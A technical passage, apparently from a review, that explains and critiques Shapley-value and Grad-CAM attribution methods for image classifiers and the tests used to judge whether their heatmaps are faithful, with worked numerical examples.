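The SHAP software package also has an estimator for images called the Partition Explainer, or Partition SHAP, which starts with large blocks and divides only some of them further. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm, which first cuts the image in half across its longer side. Running the classifier twice, with a different half visible each time, is enough to measure what each half adds when the other is hidden and when it is visible. Each half's attribution is the average of these two values. The algorithm then splits a half in two and repeats the procedure.

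These averages are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to teams. For a pixel i in the half T₁ of a block T = T₁ ∪ T₂, the rule is

Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q, T₁) + ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

where Q is whatever is visible outside the block. If the algorithm doesn't divide T any further, T adds v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q), and its pixels share this equally.

The number of runs roughly quadruples with every round of cuts, because the algorithm has to evaluate each half both with and without its partner. Five full rounds produce 32 blocks and take 682 runs, and a sixth would raise the total to 2,730. The software therefore sets a fixed limit on runs and always divides the block with the largest total attribution next. Blocks it has not divided when it reaches the limit stay large and evenly coloured, so an even colour may mean only that the runs ran out before that block could be divided.

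Owen values still add up to the score of the full picture minus that of the empty one, but they can differ a lot from Shapley values. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if at least two of three similar patches are visible and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each patch has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first cut puts patches A and B in one block and C in the other, C is added only when A and B are both hidden, and the score stays at 0, or when both are visible, and it stays at 1. C therefore has an Owen value of 0, while A and B get 1/2 each, purely because of where the cut was made. Partition SHAP assumes in effect that segments in different blocks interact only as whole blocks.

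### Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP

Some estimators save time by using the network's internal calculations. Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT, an older method that runs a picture and a reference picture through the network and records how much they differ at every step. For each simple component, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU, Deep SHAP calculates exactly how much each input contributes to the difference in the output, then divides that contribution by the difference in the input to get a multiplier. It multiplies these multipliers together from the class score back to the pixels, much as a backward pass does with gradients, then multiplies the result for each pixel by the difference between the two pictures at that pixel. It usually averages the results over several reference pictures, each of which requires about one forward and one backward pass.

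Each component's values are exact, but chaining them together treats the whole network as if it were linear. Suppose the score is ReLU(2a + b − 1), where a and b are two pixels that equal 1 in the picture and 0 in the reference. The score is 1 with only a visible, 0 with only b, and 2 with both, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. Deep SHAP instead gives 1.33 and 0.67. It multiplies each pixel's contribution to the ReLU's input by two thirds, because the input rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2. These values add up to the correct total but divide it wrongly between the pixels, and using more reference pictures won't correct that kind of error.

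Gradient SHAP blends the picture with a randomly chosen reference picture, in random proportions, and computes the gradient of the class score at the blend. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the two pictures at that pixel and averages the results over many draws. The gradients at the blends can reveal evidence that the gradient at the original picture misses, such as snow to which the network's response has levelled off. But blending changes all the pixels together, whereas Shapley values compare pictures in which some segments are present and others absent. For the two pixels above, Gradient SHAP also ends up at 1.33 and 0.67. With a limited number of draws, the values only approximately add up to the correct total.

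### Networks trained to estimate Shapley values

*FastSHAP* (2021) does most of the computation in advance by training a second network, the explainer, to output all the attributions for an image at once. Covert and colleagues adapted this method to vision transformers as ViT Shapley, with the 196 patches as segments.

Training doesn't require any known Shapley values. The software takes a picture, draws coalitions in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights and runs the classifier on them. For each coalition, it adds up the explainer's numbers for the visible patches and compares the total with how much those patches raised the classifier's output over that for an empty picture. Training reduces the square of the difference. If the numbers for all the patches don't add up to the rise for the full picture, the software spreads the gap evenly over the patches. An explainer with the lowest possible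 error would output the exact Shapley values, and Covert and colleagues proved that the error above this minimum limits how far the estimates can be from the exact values on average.

Training the explainer took about 19 hours for photographs from ten ImageNet classes and 60 hours for a set of bone X-rays, on a computer with two graphics cards. After that, one pass through the explainer was about as accurate as running Kernel SHAP with 120,000 coalitions. The training is worthwhile for someone who needs thousands of heatmaps from one classifier, but not for a handful of pictures, since a new classifier generally needs a new explainer.

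ViT Shapley also assumes that its explainer works on images it has not seen. The proof concerns the average error, so it gives little assurance about an unusual X-ray. Adding up the attributions won't reveal a mistake either, because the software forces them to sum to the correct total. The method also divides up the class probability rather than the class score, so rival classes affect its values.

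### What replaces a removed segment

Most classifiers can't process an image with missing regions, so removed regions have to be filled in. The simplest baseline is a single colour such as black. A black region then gets a Shapley value of zero, because replacing black with black leaves the image unchanged and makes every difference in the Shapley formula zero. A heatmap of a black Labrador could therefore be blank over most of the dog even if the classifier relied heavily on the dark coat. A grey baseline causes the same problem for grey regions.

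Even "setting the pixels to zero" is ambiguous, because many programs subtract an average colour from a picture before passing it to the network. A zero pixel is black before that step and the average colour after it.

Blurring a removed segment or filling it in from the surrounding pixels gives more natural pictures, and the SHAP package offers both. But blurred grass is still green, so if the classifier uses that colour, blurring the lawn barely changes the score and the lawn gets too little credit. Infilling has a similar weakness, since replacing a dog's ear with plausible fur may still leave evidence of a dog.

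Another option is to fill the gaps with the matching parts of many other pictures and average the scores, which gives the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, in which the replacements must also fit what is still visible. If a dog's head is visible, for instance, the hidden body can be replaced only with bodies that could belong to that dog. Lundberg and Lee then simplified this with two assumptions. If the segments are independent, the conditional expectation equals the marginal one. If the classifier is also linear, averaging over many pictures gives the same result as using one average picture. A map with an average-colour baseline relies on both assumptions, but image segments are not independent and deep networks are not linear.

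The choice between conditional and marginal expectations can determine whether a heatmap reveals a shortcut. Suppose a classifier, like the one that told wolves from huskies by the snow, gives a "wolf" score of 1 if there is snow and 0 if there isn't. Suppose also that half of all pictures show a wolf on snow and the other half a husky on grass.

| Visible in a photograph of a wolf on snow | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
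|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wolf only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Snow only | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf and snow | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the wolf | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the snow | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under the marginal expectation, the snow gets all the credit. Under the conditional expectation, a visible wolf implies that the hidden part is snow, so the wolf gets half the credit even though the classifier does not use it. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a real model that predicted deaths from medical data without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with measurements that the model did use.

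They recommend marginal values for finding which inputs a model's calculation depends on, and conditional values for finding which inputs carry information about its output. Marginal values are therefore usually better for finding shortcuts, but computing them involves pasting together parts of unrelated pictures, and the classifier may react to the seams and odd combinations. Conditional values avoid this in principle, but they require training another model to estimate what could plausibly fill each gap, and that model can be wrong.

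### Pictures unlike any in training

Covert and colleagues measured how vision transformers' predictions change when random patches are removed from a picture. They tried several ways of removing patches, including setting them to zero, replacing them with patches from other pictures, and making the transformer ignore them. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods changed the predictions only slightly. As more patches were removed, the predictions moved further from those for the full picture.

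In a random ordering, a patch is equally likely to appear early or late, so about three quarters of the changes that permutation sampling records happen with more than a quarter of the picture missing. Most of the evidence behind a Shapley value therefore comes from pictures on which the classifier may already be behaving abnormally.

To remedy this, Covert and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier on incomplete pictures, with the original's output for the full picture as the target. The copy's predictions drifted much less, and it made little difference whether it ignored the missing patches or received zeros in their place. ViT Shapley uses this copy to compute its values. However, the copy learns to predict the original's output for the whole picture from the visible patches, which amounts to a conditional expectation. Given only the wolf, it would learn to output "wolf" because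 wolves always appeared against snow in training. ViT Shapley could therefore attribute to the animal a decision that the original classifier based on the snow.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) compared six single-image baselines on 200 ordinary and satellite photographs, using three classifiers and two tests. The insertion test adds the segments back to an empty picture, starting with the highest attribution, and measures how quickly the classifier's output recovers. The deletion test removes segments from the full picture in the same order and measures how quickly the output falls.

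| Baseline | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the picture | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

Black did worst on both measures, mainly because of the satellite photographs, where black areas seem to have disrupted the classifiers' predictions. No baseline was best on both. It is also hard to tell how far the differences reflect the quality of the maps, because the test fills the removed areas with the same baseline used to compute the map. White may have the lowest deletion score simply because white areas disrupt a classifier's predictions more than grey ones do.

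### What counts as a segment

A heatmap can't show differences within a segment. If one segment covers both a dog's ear and the snow behind it, it gets a single value, and the map doesn't show which of the two mattered. Smaller segments separate the ear from the snow but require more runs of the classifier. Their values may also be very small, because hiding a few pixels of fur rarely changes the classifier's output much while the rest of the dog is visible.

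Regular grids are simple and can match the patches of a vision transformer. Superpixels are irregular segments that a program forms from neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so they follow outlines better. Both are fixed before the classifier runs. If a superpixel joins a white dog's leg to the snow, Kernel SHAP cannot separate them later. Merging segments can also change the Shapley values of other segments. In the example with three similar patches, joining A and B into one superpixel lowers C's value from 1/3 to 0.

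Rashid and colleagues designed ShapBPT to combine segments that follow the picture with the ability to divide them further. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions until only the whole picture is left. At each step, it chooses the pair with the smallest value of

(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter)

where all three quantities refer to the merged region, and the first adds up the squared ranges of the red, green and blue values. Small regions of even colour and compact shape therefore merge first, while a dark dog and a pale wall stay separate until late. The record of the merges is a binary partition tree. ShapBPT then works down from the top of this tree just as Partition SHAP works through its rectangles, using Owen values and dividing the region with the largest attribution.

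Rashid and colleagues tested whether this helps by replacing the classifier with a formula whose score is the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible. The correct attributions are then known, since every pixel of the object contributes equally and the background contributes nothing. On 574 ImageNet photographs, ShapBPT came closer to the correct map than Partition SHAP did when both were given 100, 500 or 1,000 runs. Colour was the most important part of the merging rule. In a separate test with a real classifier, removing it reduced the best overlap between map and object by 24 per cent.

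The formula favours ShapBPT, because its score depends on one whole object and objects often differ in colour from their surroundings. ShapBPT would have less of an advantage with a classifier that uses a faint texture across the whole picture. Its tree also depends only on the picture, so the first cuts follow the strongest colour differences whether or not the classifier uses them. With a small evaluation budget, a map may therefore have a crisp outline because the photograph does. The problem with Owen values also remains, because regions on different branches interact only as blocks.

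Owen values require regions that divide neatly into smaller ones. Rashid and colleagues considered starting from the object outlines produced by Segment Anything, a widely used modern segmentation model, but these can overlap and don't form a tree, so they would need further processing first.

MorphoSHAP uses shapes found by brightness. For every brightness level, it collects the connected areas that are darker than that level and those that are at least as bright, and fills their holes. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested. MorphoSHAP sorts the shapes by area and drops those that overlap too much with shapes it has already kept. It estimates the Shapley values of the remaining shapes with Kernel SHAP, using 1,024 coalitions and a mid-grey baseline.

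MorphoSHAP also gives each shape a size and a name such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated", so it can put an explanation into words, for example that a large elongated structure supports the prediction. On about 500 photographs of traffic signs, it found and correctly named the sign's shape 74 per cent of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for classifiers that rely on fine textures.

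MorphoSHAP's heatmap can highlight pixels that the classifier doesn't use, because the shapes can lie inside one another. A pixel is visible if any visible shape contains it, and its colour on the heatmap shows the sum of the Shapley values of all the shapes that contain it. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 when a dog's eye is visible and 0 otherwise, and MorphoSHAP has found two shapes, the eye and the whole head. Showing either shape reveals the eye, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. On the heatmap, the eye gets 1 and the rest of the head gets 0.5, even though only the eye affects the score.

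MorphoSHAP also never removes the parts of a picture that lie outside all its shapes. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by an even stretch of snow that belongs to no shape. The snow stays visible in every coalition, including the "empty" one, so its effect goes into the constant φ_0 and the heatmap leaves the snow blank.

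## Do the heatmaps pass tests of faithfulness?

Grad-CAM and SHAP can both highlight parts of an image that the classifier doesn't use. Researchers have no correct heatmaps to compare against, so they test faithfulness indirectly, and their tests often disagree.

### Boxes and pointing

Researchers can compare a heatmap with the boxes that people have drawn around the labelled objects in many ImageNet photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel whose value was at least 15 per cent of the map's peak and drew a box around the largest connected patch. When the classifier was allowed five guesses at the class, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 failed to locate the object in 46.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 51.5 per cent for plain gradients and 45.1 per cent for CAM. The pointing game is a simpler test that uses only the highest point of the map, and the score is the share of pictures in which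 that point lies on the object.

Both tests measure plausibility, because the people who drew the boxes knew nothing about the classifier. If a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map would mark the snow and miss the box around the animal every time. For this reason, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) leaves out a common measure of overlap with the object.

Blurring the regions people choose does tend to lower a classifier's score, though. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three art and design professionals to mark the regions that make a photograph "diagonal", "symmetric" and so on. Blurring the regions they agreed on lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's score for that label by 1.02 on average, compared with 0.16 for random regions of the same area. But a closer match to the experts'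 regions did not always mean a larger effect. The paper also compared two methods of picking regions from a ready-made set. Blurring the regions picked by the method that overlapped more with the experts' choice lowered the score by 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the other method.

A classifier may also need only part of an object. If it recognises a bird by its beak, a map that marks only the beak explains the classification better than one that covers the whole bird, even though it overlaps less with the bird's outline. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) introduces an attribution method that beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and the related Score-CAM on tests that remove or restore pixels in photographs of birds and pets, but Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the animals' outlines.

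### Hiding one patch at a time

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, by hiding patches of a picture and recording how much the class score changed. They compared the resulting occlusion map with each method's heatmap using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the patches in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 PASCAL photographs, the correlation averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods.

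A correlation of 0.254 is weak. For two patches picked at random, Grad-CAM and the occlusion map would agree on which mattered more roughly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Grad-CAM's lead over CAM is also hard to interpret. The two methods give essentially the same map on networks that CAM can handle, so the difference probably comes from the changes that CAM required to VGG-16.

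The occlusion map can also be wrong. If a network needs to see only one of a dog's two ears, hiding either ear alone doesn't change the network's score, so the occlusion map leaves both blank. A low correlation between a heatmap and the occlusion map therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests avoid part of this problem by removing or restoring pixels cumulatively, starting with the highest attributions. They have become the most common tests of faithfulness. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trace them to a 2018 paper by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko. If d is the number of pixels or segments and c(i) is the classifier's output after i steps, the area under the curve is

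AUC = (1/d) Σ_i c(i)

which is simply the average output over all the steps.

The photograph of a dog from the Shapley example illustrates this. Its "dog" score was 0.9 with everything visible, 0.5 with only the head, 0.3 with only the body and 0.1 with neither, and the background made no difference. One map ranks the head first, then the body, then the background, and another ranks them in the reverse order.

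| Test and order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: head, body, background | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Deletion: background, body, head | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Insertion: head, body, background | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Insertion: background, body, head | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

A map does well if its deletion average is low and its insertion average is high. Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion average from the insertion average, which gives 0.60 for the first map and −0.07 for the second.

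These tests depend only on the order of the attributions, so a map with attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 gets the same result as one with 0.9, 0.01 and 0. They therefore cannot show whether SHAP's attributions divide the score in the right proportions, which is one of its main claimed advantages.

Grad-CAM's results depend heavily on the images. For photographs of hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports a deletion average of 0.081, against 0.211 for deleting pixels at random, and an insertion average of 0.888, against 0.605 for random insertion. These scores show that the heatmaps clearly highlighted something the network used. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports worse results than chance for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a small convolutional network that recognises plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Their deletion averages were about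 0.35, against 0.225 for random deletion.

*AgroVisNet* explains this by noting that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so cutting out one compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. Random deletion also has an advantage because it makes small holes everywhere, which may destroy the leaf's fine texture long before much of the leaf is gone. A poor deletion score can therefore mean that the evidence is spread out, and not necessarily that the map is wrong.

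Some studies also multiply the picture by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and measure how much confidence the classifier loses. Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on the leaves, with an average loss of 41.5 per cent against 61.6 per cent. But a map with the maximum value everywhere would leave the picture unchanged, so the classifier would lose no confidence. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

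Most of these tests also track only one class, so they can't check an explanation of why the classifier chose husky over shih-tzu. For such explanations, Elisha and colleagues propose tracking the difference between the two classes' probabilities during deletion.

### When the test and the method share a baseline

A removal test must replace the pixels it deletes with other values, so it needs a baseline, as SHAP does. If both use the same baseline, SHAP has an advantage in the test.

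The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a brightness of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9. Painting the first pixel black lowers the score by 0.3, and painting the second black lowers it by 0.9. SHAP with a black baseline gives the pixels exactly these values, so it ranks them in the best possible order for a test that paints pixels black. Plain gradients, which are the weights 3 and 1, rank them in the wrong order.

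Now suppose the test instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to a pixel's brightness. On average, this changes the score by 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. The gradients now rank the pixels correctly and SHAP ranks them wrongly, although the classifier and both maps are the same.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens for linear classifiers in general. With a black baseline, the methods with the best deletion score are occlusion, gradients multiplied by the input and two others. With added noise, they are plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The paper does not list SHAP, but for a linear classifier with a black baseline, SHAP is identical to multiplying the gradient by the input.

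Picard and colleagues found the same problem in a deep network, which is not linear. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed considerably with the baseline. A researcher could therefore choose a baseline that makes a favoured method look good.

In other studies, the choice of baseline made less difference. Elisha and colleagues tried blur, noise and several other replacements with their own measures and saw the same trends each time. Møller and colleagues found that three methods ranked in the same order under noise, black and blur. But the methods' scores were far apart (0.14, 0.27 and 0.43 under noise), so a change of baseline was unlikely to reorder them. The baseline probably matters most when methods have similar scores, as Grad-CAM and SHAP often do.

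Insertion rankings varied less than deletion rankings in the experiments by Picard and colleagues, but this offers limited reassurance. An insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of baseline, and 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike those the network had learned from. By comparison, 80 per cent of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly normal. The insertion test may therefore mainly reward maps that restore a normal-looking picture quickly.

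Among the usual baselines, those that removed more information also produced stranger pictures, and the network often confidently labelled an image that contained only the baseline. Picard and colleagues instead generated a baseline image for each network, designed to produce no activity in the layer before the class scores. It removed information with less distortion than the other baselines.

### Removing pixels and retraining

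ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with abnormal pictures by training a network on them. Researchers compute heatmaps for the whole dataset, replace the most highlighted pixels in every picture, and train a new network on the altered pictures. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the highlighted pixels must have contained useful information. Removing the pixels that a good attribution method highlights should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels.

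ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. If someone removed the snow from all the wolf photographs and retrained, the new network could learn to recognise wolves by their faces and might do just as well. The snow would then seem unimportant under ROAR, even though the original classifier relied on it. The new network may also learn from the shapes of the holes, for example by recognising a bird from its outline after the software cuts out the pixels Grad-CAM highlighted.

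ROAR also takes a lot of computation, especially for SHAP. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so computing a SHAP map for each one with 1,000 coalitions would take about 1.3 billion runs of the classifier before any retraining. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) measured ROAR for a method that explains predictions by recurring visual concepts, but used other tests for Grad-CAM.

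The *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* review found that four tests, ROAR, its later variant ROAD, insertion and deletion, ranked attribution methods differently. It attributes this partly to the tests, because they all use altered pictures that may differ from real ones.

### Scrambling the network

Randomisation tests change the network while keeping the image the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers, one block at a time from the output down. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals.

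A second test used a network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The network memorised the wrong labels, with more than 95 per cent accuracy on its training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed as the weights became random, and they broke into disconnected pieces when the labels were shuffled. Guided Grad-CAM failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues showed that maps of this kind look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A map that stays the same whatever the network has learned can't help someone find a fault in the network.

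Grad-CAM's pass depends somewhat on the measure of similarity. Under structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Grad-CAM. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are always smooth blobs, which tend to resemble each other.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP. Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling use only the classifier's outputs, so their values have to change when the outputs do. The case of Gradient SHAP is less clear, because it multiplies gradients by the difference between the picture and a reference. Two older methods that do a similar multiplication still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several of the classifier's blocks, although positive and negative values were by then thoroughly mixed up. A viewer could easily have taken these maps for real explanations.

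Møller and colleagues later ran a randomisation test on Gradient SHAP and Grad-CAM++. The average rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling was 0.015 for Gradient SHAP and −0.082 for Grad-CAM++, so both passed.

Passing the weight-randomisation test is necessary for a map to be faithful, but far from sufficient. A program that used a network's weights to generate random blotches would pass, because changing the weights would change the blotches. Grad-CAM passed, yet in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted a strip of the picture that could not affect the score.

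Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had distorted the results of these tests. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, for example, there is little to highlight except the digit, so two very different networks could legitimately have similar maps. The researchers' experiments with specially designed tasks suggested that some of the failures were due more to the tasks than to the attribution methods.

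Binder and colleagues raised two further objections to the test in 2023. They showed that uninformative, noisy maps do very well on it, which makes it a poor way to rank methods. They also showed that when only the upper layers are randomised, strongly active channels in the lower layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so the map should change only partly and a method shouldn't be penalised for that. This second objection does less to excuse Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps stayed nearly the same even when every layer had been randomised.

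Other researchers responded with revised versions of the test. Göller and colleagues applied the original and two revisions to Grad-CAM on 90 networks, taken from different stages of training. All the scores were zero or very small, which would normally count as an excellent result, but Göller and colleagues attributed them to noise and concluded that these measures are not suited to Grad-CAM.

### Comparing the two methods

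Few studies directly compare Grad-CAM and SHAP on images. Møller and colleagues tested methods closely related to both, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG-16, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. The scores are the insertion average minus the deletion average, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM, a network trained to produce maps | 0.494 |
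| RISE, which hides random parts of the picture | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.343 |
| Plain gradients | 0.294 |

Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Gradient SHAP, and both were well behind Ra-NEM, the method that Møller and colleagues introduced. Ra-NEM's lead is unsurprising because its training directly optimises this kind of score. The table also gives little evidence about Kernel SHAP, which hides segments instead of using gradients. RISE works more like Kernel SHAP and did better than both Grad-CAM++ and Gradient SHAP, but it took about 1,000 times as long as Grad-CAM++. It also did poorly on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, which the average doesn't show.

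Göller and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Klein and colleagues that included SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. It covered several datasets and types of network and found no clear winner.

Results for Grad-CAM alone vary just as much. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) compared it with ten other methods, not including SHAP, on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. The study ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks, so an average rank of 1 would mean that Grad-CAM was best on all six measures.

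| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.67 | 2.17 | 6.17 |
| CT scans | 7.78 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Eye images | 4.42 | 2.67 | 4.92 |
| Microscopy | 4.72 | 3.06 | 4.94 |
| Skin images | 5.50 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Ultrasound | 4.83 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank of all the methods on ImageNet and the worst on CT scans, so a good result on everyday photographs is weak support for using it in a hospital. Results can also differ between networks of the same type. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did much worse with CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, than with ViT-Base, although the two have the same transformer design and differ mainly in how they were trained.

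The measures also disagreed with each other. For ViT-Base on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods, 0.525, but its deletion score was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 of Guided Integrated Gradients (lower is better). Kowsar and colleagues think that its coarse maps cover the important regions, which restores the prediction quickly, but also cover a lot that doesn't matter. How stable the maps were didn't indicate how faithful they were. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* likewise found that Grad-CAM maps of a DenseNet could be very stable but do badly on deletion, possibly because they kept highlighting the same irrelevant region.

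Göller and colleagues found no consistent trend in the faithfulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps as classifiers became more accurate, for any of the three types of network they tested. They followed VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt networks through training, as accuracy rose from about 10 to 80 per cent, and measured how closely the attributions of removed pixels matched the change in the prediction.

Different methods also give different explanations of the same network. In *A comparative analysis of explainable AI (XAI) techniques*, Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM, LIME and two other methods to classifiers of cats and dogs. All four often marked sensible features, such as faces, eyes and outlines, but their agreement on which features were critical was only marginal.

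### Equally good classifiers, different maps

Even a perfect attribution method would not give every good classifier the same map. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 small ResNets that differed only in random details, such as their starting weights or the order of the training pictures. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was around 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

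The researchers then took pairs of networks that gave a picture the same label and calculated what share of their most highlighted pixels were the same. They found that networks of similar accuracy could base the same answer on different pixels. None of the four attribution methods they used was Grad-CAM or SHAP, but they cite a 2022 study by Watson and colleagues in which SHAP explanations also changed significantly with the starting weights and the order of the training data.

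*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) examined Grad-CAM in networks that predicted how authentic people would find an AI-generated picture, rather than naming objects. The researchers trained new final layers ten times for each of six pretrained networks. For each network, the ten Grad-CAM maps of a picture were very similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some of this agreement was expected, because the convolutional layers stayed fixed and so all ten versions used the same feature maps.

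Maps from different types of network agreed only weakly to moderately, even when the networks' predictions were about equally good. LIME maps agreed less, and correlations between maps from a method that hides small patches were mostly near zero.

This kind of disagreement doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful. The two VGG networks in the study produced Grad-CAM maps unlike those of the other networks, and a separate analysis showed that these two were mostly predicting a picture's technical quality rather than how authentic it looked. Their maps may have differed because they used different evidence. But someone with only a VGG network and its heatmaps could have wrongly concluded that the red areas make a picture look authentic to people.

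## Can Shapley values tell how a classifier would react to a change?

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 1 if at least one of the cat's ears is visible and 0 otherwise. In a photograph that shows both ears, each ear has a Shapley value of 0.5. But hiding only one ear, whichever it is, leaves the score at 1, so a viewer who expects the score to drop by 0.5 would be wrong.

Two quite different classifiers give the ears the same values:

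| | Needs one ear | Needs both ears | Adds half for each ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both ears visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with one ear visible | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each ear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in score after hiding one ear | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The calculation is correct. Each value is an average over both orders of adding the ears, and here the averages are equal even though the numbers being averaged differ. The heatmap shows only the averages.

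### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem goes well beyond redundant features. They imagine a user who sees only the attributions for one input and has to decide between two accounts of how the score behaves when a feature changes a little, for example that it rises or that it stays level. Their main theorem has four conditions:

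- The attribution method is complete, which amounts to Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy: Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], where E[f(X)] is the average score over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions of the features, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline at least sometimes falls outside the range of changes the user cares about.
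- The possible models include ones that show either behaviour near the input and continue in straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

SHAP with marginal expectations is complete and linear. So is integrated gradients, the quantity that Gradient SHAP estimates.

Under these conditions, any rule for reading the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

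where both terms are worst-case rates of correct answers, one for each of the two accounts. A user who ignores the heatmap and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off.

An example with a single patch of brightness t shows why. Suppose t = 1 in the picture, the baseline is 0, and the scale allows values above 1.

| Score as a function of t | Score at t = 1 | Score at t = 0 | Attribution | Score after dimming to 0.9 |
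|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| min(2t, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3t, 2 − t) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the change in score when the feature goes from 0 to 1. The attribution doesn't depend on the scores in between, so for the same attribution, dimming the feature slightly can lower the score, leave it unchanged or raise it.

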